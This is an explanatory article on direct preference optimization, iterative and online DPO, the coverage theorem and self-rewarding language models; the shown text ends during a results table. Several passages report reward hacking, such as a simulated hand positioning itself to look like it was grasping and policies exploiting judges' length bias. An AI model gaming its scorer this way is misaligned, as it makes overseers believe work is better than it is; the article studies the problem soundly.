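# Iterative DPO and self-rewarding language models: the return to online feedback

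## Preference training, DPO and what "online" means

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Someone reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like it. The original DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons. Iterative DPO collects new ones during training by repeatedly sampling answers from the partly trained model, having a grader judge them, and training on the results. In self-rewarding training, the model also does the grading.

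DPO simplifies an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT. DPO is easier to follow once you know how RLHF works.

### From comparisons to a reward

Preference training starts from a model that already follows instructions, usually one fine-tuned on good example answers. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. For a prompt x, the policy assigns each possible answer y a probability, written π(y|x), and samples its answer from that distribution.

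*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to collect preference data, which is to sample two answers to a prompt and ask a person which is better. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer form a preference pair. These judgments are often easier to get than answers written by experts, but they record only which answer was better, not by how much.

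Turning wins into scores takes an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives it 95%.

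A reward model is a network that estimates these hidden scores. It is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the labelled winners tend to outscore the losers. The trained model can then score answers that no person has read.

The last step of RLHF uses those scores to improve the policy. The objective is:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

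The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference model π_ref, normally the policy before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures this drift as the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for a given amount of drift.

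The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, and is most accurate on answers like those it was trained on. In Rafailov and colleagues' account of RLHF, the penalty is meant to keep the policy near those answers and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) notes that language models trained without the penalty often learn to write nonsense.

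Developers normally maximise this objective with reinforcement learning, using an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Developers have to keep several large models in memory and generate text throughout training, which is often unstable.

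### How DPO gets rid of the reward model

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which researchers knew before DPO:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the reference model can give only two answers, both equally likely, and one scores a point higher than the other. With β = 1, the best policy gives the better answer a probability of 73%. This rises to 88% with β = 0.5 and to nearly 100% with β = 0.1.

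The formula is hard to use directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. What Rafailov and colleagues did was to turn it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term now depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and in that difference the term cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains two language models and no reward model. Substituting the trainable policy for the optimal one, and asking it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss for a pair with winner y_w and loser y_l:

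loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The loss falls when the policy raises the winner's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises the loser's. DPO still has a reward, β log(π/π_ref), which the policy defines implicitly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that people often miss this and think DPO has no reward model at its core.

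So DPO removes both the separate reward model and the need to generate text during training. It needs only preference pairs and the probabilities that two models assign to them. This did not reduce quality in the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Later comparisons slightly favour reinforcement learning, according to Lambert, but developers kept using DPO because it is much easier to run. Models trained with it include Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3.

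DPO still relies on preference labels, so it inherits the labellers' many mistakes. Casper and colleagues cite three RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Some of this disagreement reflects differences in taste, which a single score per answer cannot represent.

The DPO update gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the opposite order to the label. This is sensible if the label is right, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler loss without the weighting could make the model degenerate. But if the label is wrong, the pair gets the most weight when the implicit reward ranks it correctly. Conservative DPO, one of the variants that Lambert lists, assumes that some share of the labels is wrong, which reduces the effect but does not identify the bad labels.

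A second weakness comes more from the fixed data than from the labels. The loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser. In practice, as Lambert describes, the probabilities of both answers often fall, with the loser's falling faster. The lost probability may go to answers that are not in the dataset. Those answers have no labels, and an algorithm that never samples from the policy cannot find out what they are.

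### Offline, online and on-policy

Suppose a team wants a model to explain science to children. On Monday it samples pairs of answers to questions such as "Why is the sky blue?" from its starting model and asks people to choose between them. It then trains on those pairs for a week. This is offline training, because all the answers and labels were collected before training began. By Thursday the model might open every explanation with a joke, but the team has no feedback on whether children like the jokes.

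Now suppose the team samples new answers from the current policy every morning and asks people to compare them. Training is online, because new labels arrive while it is under way. The answers are also on-policy, because the current policy generated them. The two usually go together, but not always. If the team collected new labels each morning on answers from another company's model, its training would be online but its data would be off-policy.

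On-policy data stops being on-policy once the model is updated. *OffSeeker* (2026), an AI agent for long research tasks, was trained with offline DPO on roughly 21,000 preference pairs. Its fine-tuned model attempted each task several times, and the two best attempts were paired with the two worst. All the pairs therefore came from the policy as it stood before the first DPO update. The literature uses "on-policy" loosely. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), for example, studies methods that are both online and on-policy but calls them simply on-policy.

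Methods can be online to different degrees. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure this with s, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates the answers. Training is fully online at s = 1, when every batch comes from the latest policy, and offline if the model is never refreshed. Iterative DPO lies in between, fairly close to the offline end, because it usually works through a whole dataset before sampling again.

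The same experiments help distinguish online training from reinforcement learning, which are often confused. PPO is both online and a form of reinforcement learning, while the original DPO is neither. But the DPO loss doesn't restrict where the pairs come from, so DPO can run online with the loss unchanged. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes one such method, online AI feedback, in which the current policy writes two answers at each step, another language model picks the better one, and the ordinary DPO update follows.

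Lanchantin and colleagues compared DPO at several values of s with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that favours answers scoring above the average of their group. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which solved 47.4% of the problems in a mathematics test called Math500. Offline DPO raised this to 53.7%. Semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO all scored between 57.2% and 58.9%, too close to rank given the standard errors. On open-ended requests, whether online DPO or GRPO scored higher depended on the benchmark and the grading model, but both scored well above offline DPO. The results suggest that much of the gap people had attributed to the algorithm came from the age of the data, though they cover only one 8-billion-parameter model and do not settle whether reinforcement learning has an edge elsewhere.

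### Who grades the new answers, and what can go wrong

Newly generated answers must be labeled, and people are too slow and expensive to do this at every step. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution. For most other requests, developers use a reward model or an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare answers.

The judge's prompt can be simple. In one prompt from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of online DPO, the judge sees an instruction, two responses and criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and is told to reply only with the number of the better response, 0 or 1. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) instead uses the probabilities the judge assigns to the two possible answers, so a close call produces a label near 50-50.

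Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts on summaries against those of human raters and found that it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. On comparisons involving DPO's summaries, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, and people agreed with each other 65% of the time. The same check also found a bias. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and it gave DPO a win rate of 47%, compared with 58% from people. When the prompt also asked it to consider conciseness, its figure rose to 54%. A consistent bias like this matters more than the agreement rate suggests, because a policy can learn to produce what the judge favors.

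The policy then earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scorer instead of doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. Casper and colleagues describe a robotics case in which researchers trained a simulated hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched it on a flat screen. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping. This requires no intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores well, and the wrong behaviour did so from that angle.

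A policy trained with offline DPO can also overfit the quirks of its fixed set of labels, but none of its new answers are graded during training. In online training, a judge grades the policy's new answers, and if one wins because of a flaw in the judge, it enters the next batch of training data as an example to follow.

Casper and colleagues sort problems with RLHF by whether they can be solved within its framework. A problem is *tractable* if improved methods could deal with it there, and *fundamental* if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Better methods can still ease a fundamental problem, but developers have to avoid the rest of it or compensate with other safeguards. The paper classes careless labelling as tractable, because better working conditions and quality checks would reduce it, and reward hacking as fundamental, because it remains possible as long as the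 reward model is imperfect.

One of their tractable problems closely resembles iterative training. When the policy's own answers become the reward model's training data, features that the reward model overrates become more common in that data and underrated ones disappear, until few examples remain that could correct the error. This problem is not obviously tractable when the labels come from another model or from the policy itself. They say the boundary is soft, and their sorting rests on judgment, not experiments. They also had human feedback in mind, and thought AI feedback could not be a complete solution because someone must first ensure that the AI giving it is aligned. A natural way to apply their test to a DPO loop is to ask whether a better-built loop would remove the fault or whether fixing it requires information that the loop does not contain.

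Iterative DPO brings back much of the work that DPO removed. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes a pipeline in which developers first fit an explicit preference model and then use it to label the policy's new samples, so training again requires a separate scorer and text generation. This adds considerable computing time, and the paper's offline alternative cuts training time by about 42%. The effect on reliability is harder to state, but if DPO owed its simplicity to fixed data, collecting new data in every round may bring back other problems too.

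## How iterative DPO works and what fresh samples add

Iterative DPO trains a model in repeated rounds, using the ordinary DPO loss. After each round, the newly trained policy generates answers, and a scorer grades them to provide training data for the next round.

### One round, step by step

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published a recipe with its code and data, which makes it convenient to follow. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on instructions and then ran three rounds of DPO, each with 20,000 new prompts. The policy wrote eight answers to every prompt, half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7, which favors likely words more strongly. A reward model scored all eight, and the best and worst became a preference pair unless the two were identical.

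Here is an example with invented scores, using the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" and four answers instead of eight.

| Answer | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Air scatters blue light more than red | 2.4 |
| B | The same explanation after a long introduction | 1.9 |
| C | Air scatters sunlight, with nothing about colour | 0.7 |
| D | The sky reflects the sea | −1.1 |

A is the winner, D is the loser, and B and C are discarded. The numbers are not used again, because the DPO loss uses only the fact that A beat D.

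At the start of the first round, the policy is a copy of the reference model. Both answers therefore have a log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), of zero, and the loss is −ln σ(0) = ln 2 = 0.693, which corresponds to giving each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. Suppose training raises A's log-ratio by 1 and lowers D's by 2. The policy is then about 2.7 times as likely as the reference model to write A, and about one-seventh as likely to write D. With β = 0.1, the difference in implicit reward is 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3, and the loss falls to −ln σ(0.3) = 0.554.

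The loss would also be 0.554 if A's log-ratio had fallen by 1 and D's by 4, with the probability they lost going to answers outside the dataset. In iterative DPO, the policy will probably generate some of those answers in the next round, and if they are bad, the scorer can give them low scores.

One choice developers make within this loop is how to build the pairs. Dong and colleagues wanted two answers that differ as much as possible while both remain plausible outputs of the policy. In theory the second answer should come from wherever the learner is most uncertain, but nobody can compute that uncertainty exactly for a large language model, so they used the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight answers instead. To get variety, Anthropic had compared answers from different stages of training, and Meta's Llama 2 team had varied the temperature. Pairing the extremes also makes a small scoring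 error less likely to reverse the label. But the top-scoring answer may be the one the scorer overrates most rather than the best one.

When answers are graded only as right or wrong, there is no single best or worst to pick. In their mathematics experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues instead paired one correct answer with one incorrect answer, both chosen at random. Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one made no substantial difference. If the policy's answers to a problem are all correct or all incorrect, there is no pair to train on. This was true of roughly half the problems in each batch, so the training concentrated on problems that the policy could solve some of the time.

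Developers also choose what to carry over between rounds. As published, Dong and colleagues' algorithm trains each round on all the pairs collected so far. In practice, they continued from the previous round's weights instead of starting again, which halved the training time with no visible loss of quality. They kept the original fine-tuned model as the reference throughout. Other developers replace the reference with the latest policy, which resets the log-ratios to zero and lets the policy drift further over several rounds.

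### Origins and early results

*Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "iterative DPO". The team, at Meta, was mainly testing a rival to the DPO loss that it trained in two rounds, and it trained DPO the same way for a fair comparison. In the first round, the policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, learned from 10,000 pairs that people had labelled. It then wrote four answers to each of 20,000 new instructions, and a fixed reward model scored them. The second round used the best and worst answers to each instruction, together with the original pairs.

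The first round gave a 50.2% win rate against an older OpenAI model, as judged by a language model. The second raised it to 53.6%, though the rival loss still did slightly better at 54.7%. The second round also added 20,000 instructions that the first had not used, so it is hard to say how much of the 3.4-point gain came from the fresh answers. A control in which the starting model answered the same instructions would have separated the two effects.

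A few months later, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced online AI feedback, which sits at the online end of the scale because a language model labels a fresh pair at every training step. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* notes that the method also works with losses other than DPO's, and that it is appealing because human labels at every step would cost too much. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) criticises the method for reducing the annotator's opinion to a binary choice, and for using losses that researchers designed for offline data and never properly adapted. Its alternative trains on numerical ratings. In the example above, DPO would treat A against D the same as A against B, even though the reward model's scores were far apart in one pair and close in the other.

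Dong and colleagues wanted to make the iterative approach usable by developers who could not afford human labels. They trained their reward model on a broad mixture of public preference datasets and compared the resulting policy with one trained by ordinary offline DPO. Their main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares a policy's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled version uses a statistical correction to remove some of the advantage of longer answers.

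The model won 10.2% of these comparisons before any preference training, 22.5% after offline DPO, and 31.3% after iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder chat prompts, offline DPO scored 22.4 and iterative DPO scored 29.1. Scores on tests of knowledge and problem-solving barely changed. For example, iterative DPO scored 80.7 on grade-school mathematics against 79.8 for offline DPO, and 60.4 against 61.8 on a test of truthfulness. Dong and colleagues describe the gain as an adjustment of style and suspect that the model acquired its underlying abilities earlier, from far more data.

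Replacing the scorer could eliminate the gain. When Dong and colleagues ran the same loop with UltraRM-13B, a reward model with a stronger preference for long answers, the length-controlled win rate was 20.7%, below that of offline DPO. The resulting model also gave longer answers and did worse on most of the academic tests. They suggest that a reward model like this may favour computer code filled with comments that people find useless.

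Their own reward model had a milder form of the same bias. When they subtracted a small penalty for each character, average answer length fell by 42% and the length-controlled win rate rose to 38.1%. The Arena-Hard score, which was not corrected for length, dropped from 29.1 to 22.1. Another model scored higher on AlpacaEval, at 44.8%, but its scores on the academic tests had fallen considerably. They chose which model to present by having people read the models' answers to random prompts.

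Dong and colleagues released their models and point to an earlier public one, Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO. Its developers ran iterative preference training with a scorer of only 0.4 billion parameters and reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.4%. Before either release, Anthropic and Meta had trained Claude and Llama 2 in rounds, but with PPO instead of DPO.

### How fresh the answers need to be

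These recipes refresh the answers only a few times during training. Lanchantin and colleagues tested how much refreshing more often would help by varying s, the number of training updates between refreshes, from infinity (offline) to 1 (fully online).

In mathematics, all the fresher variants beat offline DPO on Math500, but their scores were too close to rank. On a larger and more precise test of 1,980 competition problems, the Llama-3.1-8B model began at 33.9%, and offline DPO raised it to 36.4%. With fresher answers, DPO reached 39.3% at s = 100, 39.4% at s = 10 and 39.6% at s = 1, with standard errors of about half a point. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, scored 38.8%. Fairly fresh answers therefore gained about 3 points over stale ones, with no measurable further gain from perfectly fresh answers.

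The answer-writing model does not change between refreshes, so developers can generate many answers in parallel while training continues, which lowers computing costs.

However, the finding does not quite cover conventional iterative DPO. The training set had over 250,000 problems, so at 64 per update, refreshing the answers once per full pass would mean refreshing them roughly every 4,000 updates. Even the stalest semi-online run refreshed them about forty times as often.

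For open-ended requests, the researchers used 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and an off-the-shelf reward model, Athene-RM-8B. They measured the results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard with two judges, an older GPT-4 model and GPT-4o.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
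| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Training on fresh answers improved results under both judges, and online DPO performed about as well as GRPO. But the size of the improvement depended heavily on the judge. On AlpacaEval, online DPO gained 56 points with GPT-4 as the judge and 31 with GPT-4o. Both judges compared answers from the same models, so much of the difference must come from the judges' preferences.

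The setup may also have made online training look better than it is. There were so few prompts that each run could go through its whole set almost fifty times, and answers from the starting model are probably less and less useful on later passes. Refreshing too rarely could also be a problem in itself, since the researchers found s = 100 too unstable to use on these prompts.

### Mixing checkable and uncheckable tasks

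Lanchantin and colleagues then tested whether progress on one kind of task carries over to the other by training models with online DPO on mathematics, chat prompts, or both. The AlpacaEval scores here use GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training of the 8B model | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 |
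| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Chat training alone lowered the model's mathematics score by 12 points. The resulting model beat Llama-3.1-70B on AlpacaEval, 62.8 to 43.5, although the larger model solved nearly twice as many of the mathematics problems. Training on mathematics first and then on chat left the mathematics score at 33.3%, lower than with chat training alone.

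Training worked best overall when each batch contained both problems that a program could check and requests that only the reward model could score. The model kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics and slightly improved on the chat-only result.

The researchers suggest that checkable problems help on AlpacaEval because it includes some mathematics and code questions. This is hard to accept as the main reason, since their model with the highest AlpacaEval score has the lowest score in mathematics. The amount of chat data may be a simpler explanation. The chat-only run used 1,000 prompts, while the run that went from mathematics to chat used 100,000 samples.

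In the chat experiments, answers grew longer over time because the reward model was biased towards length and the policy exploited this. The researchers left the bias in place but divided the reward by answer length when choosing which checkpoint to keep. The checkpoints chosen this way did well on the benchmarks.

In some runs on mathematics problems, the model's answers shrank to almost nothing. The starting model's short answers were more likely to be correct than its long ones, so learning to write shorter answers was reasonable at first. The collapse happened when the reference model stayed fixed, and updating it along with the policy kept training stable. The researchers call the collapse reward hacking, but the reward on held-out problems fell as the answers shrank, so it looks more like unstable training than a policy that had learned to exploit the checker.

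A less visible change was that the policy's answers to a given problem grew more alike in all the semi-online and online mathematics runs, because the policy became much more certain about each next word. This matters for a method that learns from the differences between a policy's own answers. Adding a reward for uncertainty did not reliably prevent the narrowing. There was less narrowing in the chat runs, and any in the offline run may have gone unnoticed because the researchers measured certainty on answers that the starting model had written.

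A known weakness of offline DPO is that the winner's probability falls together with the loser's. Some developers add a term to the loss to keep the winner's probability up. Lanchantin and colleagues found that this term did not help in their semi-online and online runs because, they say, the winner's probability had not fallen much without it.

### Why fresh answers help

Preference training can move a policy very far from its starting model. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's early work on Claude, in which the average ratio between an answer's probability under the trained policy and under the starting model exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion. An answer's probability is a product over all its words, so making each word of a 250-word answer about 10% more likely is enough to produce this ratio. Even with such small changes per word, a dataset from the starting model contains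 hardly any of the answers that the trained policy will eventually write.

It is still puzzling that fresh answers help when a reward model scores them, because the reward model often learns from the same preference data that offline DPO would use, so no new human judgment enters the loop. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They relabeled four public datasets with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which stood in for human raters. Offline training used those labels directly. For online training, they fitted a smaller preference model to the labels and used it to judge the policy's new answers. Both versions used the same loss, IPO, which is closely related to DPO's.

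They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so that neither method could win just by moving further from it. Online training generally had the higher win rate at a given divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. Both methods also over-optimised, with the win rate according to the large preference model rising and then falling as the policy moved away from the starting model.

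The team then tested one possible explanation, that online training does better simply because it covers a wider range of answers. They saved every pair from an online run and used them as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run exactly, so they shuffled them. On three of the four datasets, most of the online advantage disappeared, even though the policy was learning from the same pairs. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which fits the later finding that s = 10 works about as well as s = 1.

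To test whether the offline answers were simply not good enough, the team used the final online policy, which wrote very good answers, to generate a new dataset. The large preference model then labelled it. Offline training on this data improved the starting model only slightly. Data from a model close to the one they were about to train helped more. A policy seems to learn most from comparisons between answers it might currently write, and less from excellent answers it is unlikely to produce.

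They also tested how well the models could tell good answers from bad, which a policy can do because it contains an implicit reward. The separate preference models classified about 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while offline policies peaked at around 70%. This supports a conjecture by Dong and colleagues that a reward model generalises better than a policy trained on the same comparisons. If so, the reward model can learn more from the old labels and apply it to new answers, even though it adds no new opinions from labellers. Within the offline runs, however, the policies that classified better did not tend to write better answers. The online policies wrote the best answers of all, although they were slightly worse than chance at classifying the original pairs.

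The experiments used T5 models, mostly with 770 million parameters, which were small and dated even in 2024. The gap persisted with larger policies and a different type of loss. The later Llama experiments also support this result.

### The coverage theorem

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, by Kim and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of the advantage. It starts from the target policy, which maximises the true reward minus the KL penalty, and examines how well the answers in the data cover those the policy would write.

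Suppose the target policy uses an analogy in half of its explanations of science, and the starting policy does so in 1% of them. A pair of answers is informative about analogies only if exactly one of the two contains an analogy, which is true of about 2% of pairs sampled from the starting policy. If training on those pairs raises the share of answers with analogies to 10%, then 18% of the pairs in the next round will be informative. If the share of answers then rises to 30%, 42% of the pairs in the following round will be informative. In offline training, all the pairs come from the starting policy, so only about 2% are informative however long training continues.

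Kim and colleagues measure coverage by comparing how much the features of an answer vary under the target policy and the sampling policy. A yes-or-no feature with frequency p has variance p(1 − p). In this example, the variance is 0.25 under the target policy and about 0.01 under the starting policy, and their ratio gives a coverage constant C of 25. A smaller C means better coverage. If the sampling policy produces the feature in 10% of answers, C falls to 2.8, and at 30% it falls to 1.2. With many features, the combination of features that the sampling policy covers worst determines C.

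The theorem applies to a simplified family of policies:

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( θ · φ(x, y) )

Here π₀ is the starting policy, φ(x, y) is a fixed list of features of the answer, and θ holds the adjustable weights. Learning means finding the target policy's weights. Let R be the greatest distance that the policy's weights may be from them, and C(R) the worst coverage constant of any policy within that distance. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Kim and colleagues prove that:

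offline, with n pairs: worst-case error ≥ √( C(R) / n )

on-policy, with n pairs in each of K rounds: error ≤ max( R/√n , R · ηᴷ )

The offline line is a minimax bound, meaning that no offline method can guarantee a smaller error in every case. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and poor coverage multiplies the amount of data needed to reach any given error. In the on-policy line, η is between 0 and 1, so the second term shrinks by a constant factor with every round. This is the exponential convergence in the paper's title. It continues until the error reaches a floor, R/√n, which depends on the batch size but no longer on the starting policy's coverage.

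The proof follows the same logic as the analogy example. The first batch narrows down where the target's weights can be. Every policy in that smaller region has better coverage than the starting policy, so the next batch of the same size narrows the region further.

For example, with C(R) = 10,000, R = 5 and a desired error of 0.1, the offline bound requires about 10,000/0.1² = 1,000,000 pairs. The on-policy method requires roughly ln(5/0.1) ≈ 4 rounds of about 10,000 pairs each, or 40,000 in total. These formulas omit large constants, so the figures illustrate only how the required number of pairs grows.

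On-policy training still needs batches of at least about C(R) pairs, because the first batch comes from the starting policy under any method. If that policy almost never writes the kind of answer the target would, C(R) is enormous and the model learns almost nothing in the first round. Kim and colleagues suggest large batches at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and again at the end for precision. They also prove that mixing in a designed set of answers can reduce the number of rounds to two, but designing that set requires a known list of features and a separate calculation for every possible prompt.

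The theorem doesn't explain Tang and colleagues' shuffling result. If a learner pools all the pairs from an online run and finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss, the order of the pairs makes no difference. Training a neural network takes many small steps and never reaches that minimum, and in that case the order evidently matters. So coverage can explain why answers from later rounds are valuable, but it probably doesn't explain the whole advantage of training on them at the right time.

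Kim and colleagues' own experiments broadly fit the prediction. On summaries of Reddit posts, on-policy DPO improved over five rounds, while offline DPO on the first round's data levelled off early and then declined. On AlpacaEval, on-policy DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds. Three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3%, better than one on-policy round but worse than two. The offline model scored slightly higher on truthfulness than the final on-policy model.

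*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* also reports that iterative DPO consistently beat the offline version, so the direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is much less certain. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the advantage was 4 points for Kim and colleagues, 9 for Dong and colleagues, and 23 or 30 for Lanchantin and colleagues, depending on the judge. The studies differ in starting model, scorer, number of prompts and the data behind the offline baseline, and any of these could explain the spread. They also rely on language models to judge which answers are better, so a policy that has learned one model's preferences may score higher with another without giving better answers.

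### What the theorem assumes about the scorer

The convergence result depends on an exact preference oracle, a labeler that chooses each answer with precisely the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives for the true reward. If the better answer should win 73% of the time, the oracle still picks the worse one 27% of the time, but these errors average out over a large batch.

A bias in the scorer does not average out. If the scorer rates long answers higher than people would, new samples will contain more and more long answers for it to reward, and the policy will learn this preference as efficiently as it learned to use analogies. Kim and colleagues note that without an exact oracle, the policy converges to the preferences of whatever oracle it has. The theorem therefore shows that fresh answers help a policy reach the scorer's target quickly, but not how far that target is from the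 one people wanted.

A second theorem in the same paper includes the reward model's error. It concerns reward distillation, a relative of DPO in which the policy learns to match the difference between two answers' rewards instead of learning only which answer won. The bound on the final error is the largest of three terms. One shrinks with more data and another with more rounds. The third is the reward model's error, which neither change reduces. This error is measured on answers from the target policy, which does not yet exist when developers train the reward model.

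## Self-rewarding models: the policy as its own judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) at Meta and New York University proposed getting around the limits of a fixed scorer by having the policy grade its own answers. They hoped the grading would improve along with the answers.

### The argument for self-judging

Yuan and colleagues want to train models that outperform people, which they say requires better feedback than people can give. A reward model learns from human preferences, so the number and quality of those labels limit how good it can become. Developers then freeze the reward model before they train the policy, so it can't improve as the policy learns more about good answers.

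Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to treat grading as a task like any other. "Score this answer out of five and explain why" is an instruction, so a model that gets better at following instructions might also get better at grading. If it does, a model that both answers and grades will label its own answers more accurately in each round, and training on those labels will improve it further. The researchers expect these gains to stop eventually, but they think the process could first produce a better judge than anyone could train from the original human labels alone.

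Human labels limit a reward model less than this suggests. Because random errors average out, a reward model can be more accurate than a typical labeller. Errors that most labellers share remain, but a self-judge may have them too, since it also learned from human text and labels. Developers can also retrain a separate reward model, so it doesn't have to stay frozen. The argument's distinctive claim is that learning to answer better also makes a model a better judge.

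### How the loop works

Yuan and colleagues began with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote and ranked answers.

The model also needed examples of grading, but Open Assistant has rankings and no written judgments. The researchers had a model trained on the 3,200 examples grade some of the ranked answers and explain its scores. They kept a judgment only if the scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had, and they threw out some of the many judgments that gave a 4. This left 1,630 judgments for training.

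The grading prompt awards an answer up to five points. An answer earns one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth is for being clear, well organised and written as an AI assistant would write it, and the fifth is for expert quality with nothing superfluous. Before any training on judgments, the model ranked 65.1% of answer pairs the same way people had when it used this prompt, but only 26.6% when it used one that described five levels of quality to choose from.

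Each round of self-rewarding training then had five steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts in the style of eight examples.
2. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The policy graded each answer three times, and the average became its score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, unless their scores were equal.
5. DPO trained the policy on the pairs.

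Averaging several gradings helps because a five-point scale produces many ties. Suppose the policy grades each of four answers three times, with scores of 4-5-4, 4-4-4, 4-3-4 and 3-2-3. After one grading, the first three answers are tied at 4. After three, the averages are 4.33, 4.00, 3.67 and 2.67, so the first answer is the clear winner to pair against the last.

The first model was trained only on seed data. It generated and graded answers to produce 3,964 preference pairs for training the second model, which produced 6,942 pairs for the third in the same way. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but only two of them trained the policy on its own grades.

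Two variations help explain what made the loop work. In one, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 11,254 of its own answers that had scored a perfect 5, without any losing answers for comparison. The result was no better than the model trained only on the 3,200 examples. In the other, they left out the seed judgments, a small set checked against human rankings. The model then often ignored the grading format, and its scores bunched around 4, so the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs. The resulting models still improved, but they lagged far behind those trained with the seed judgments.

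### What improved and what did not

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Mean answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench: mathematics, code, reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other subjects (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
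| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

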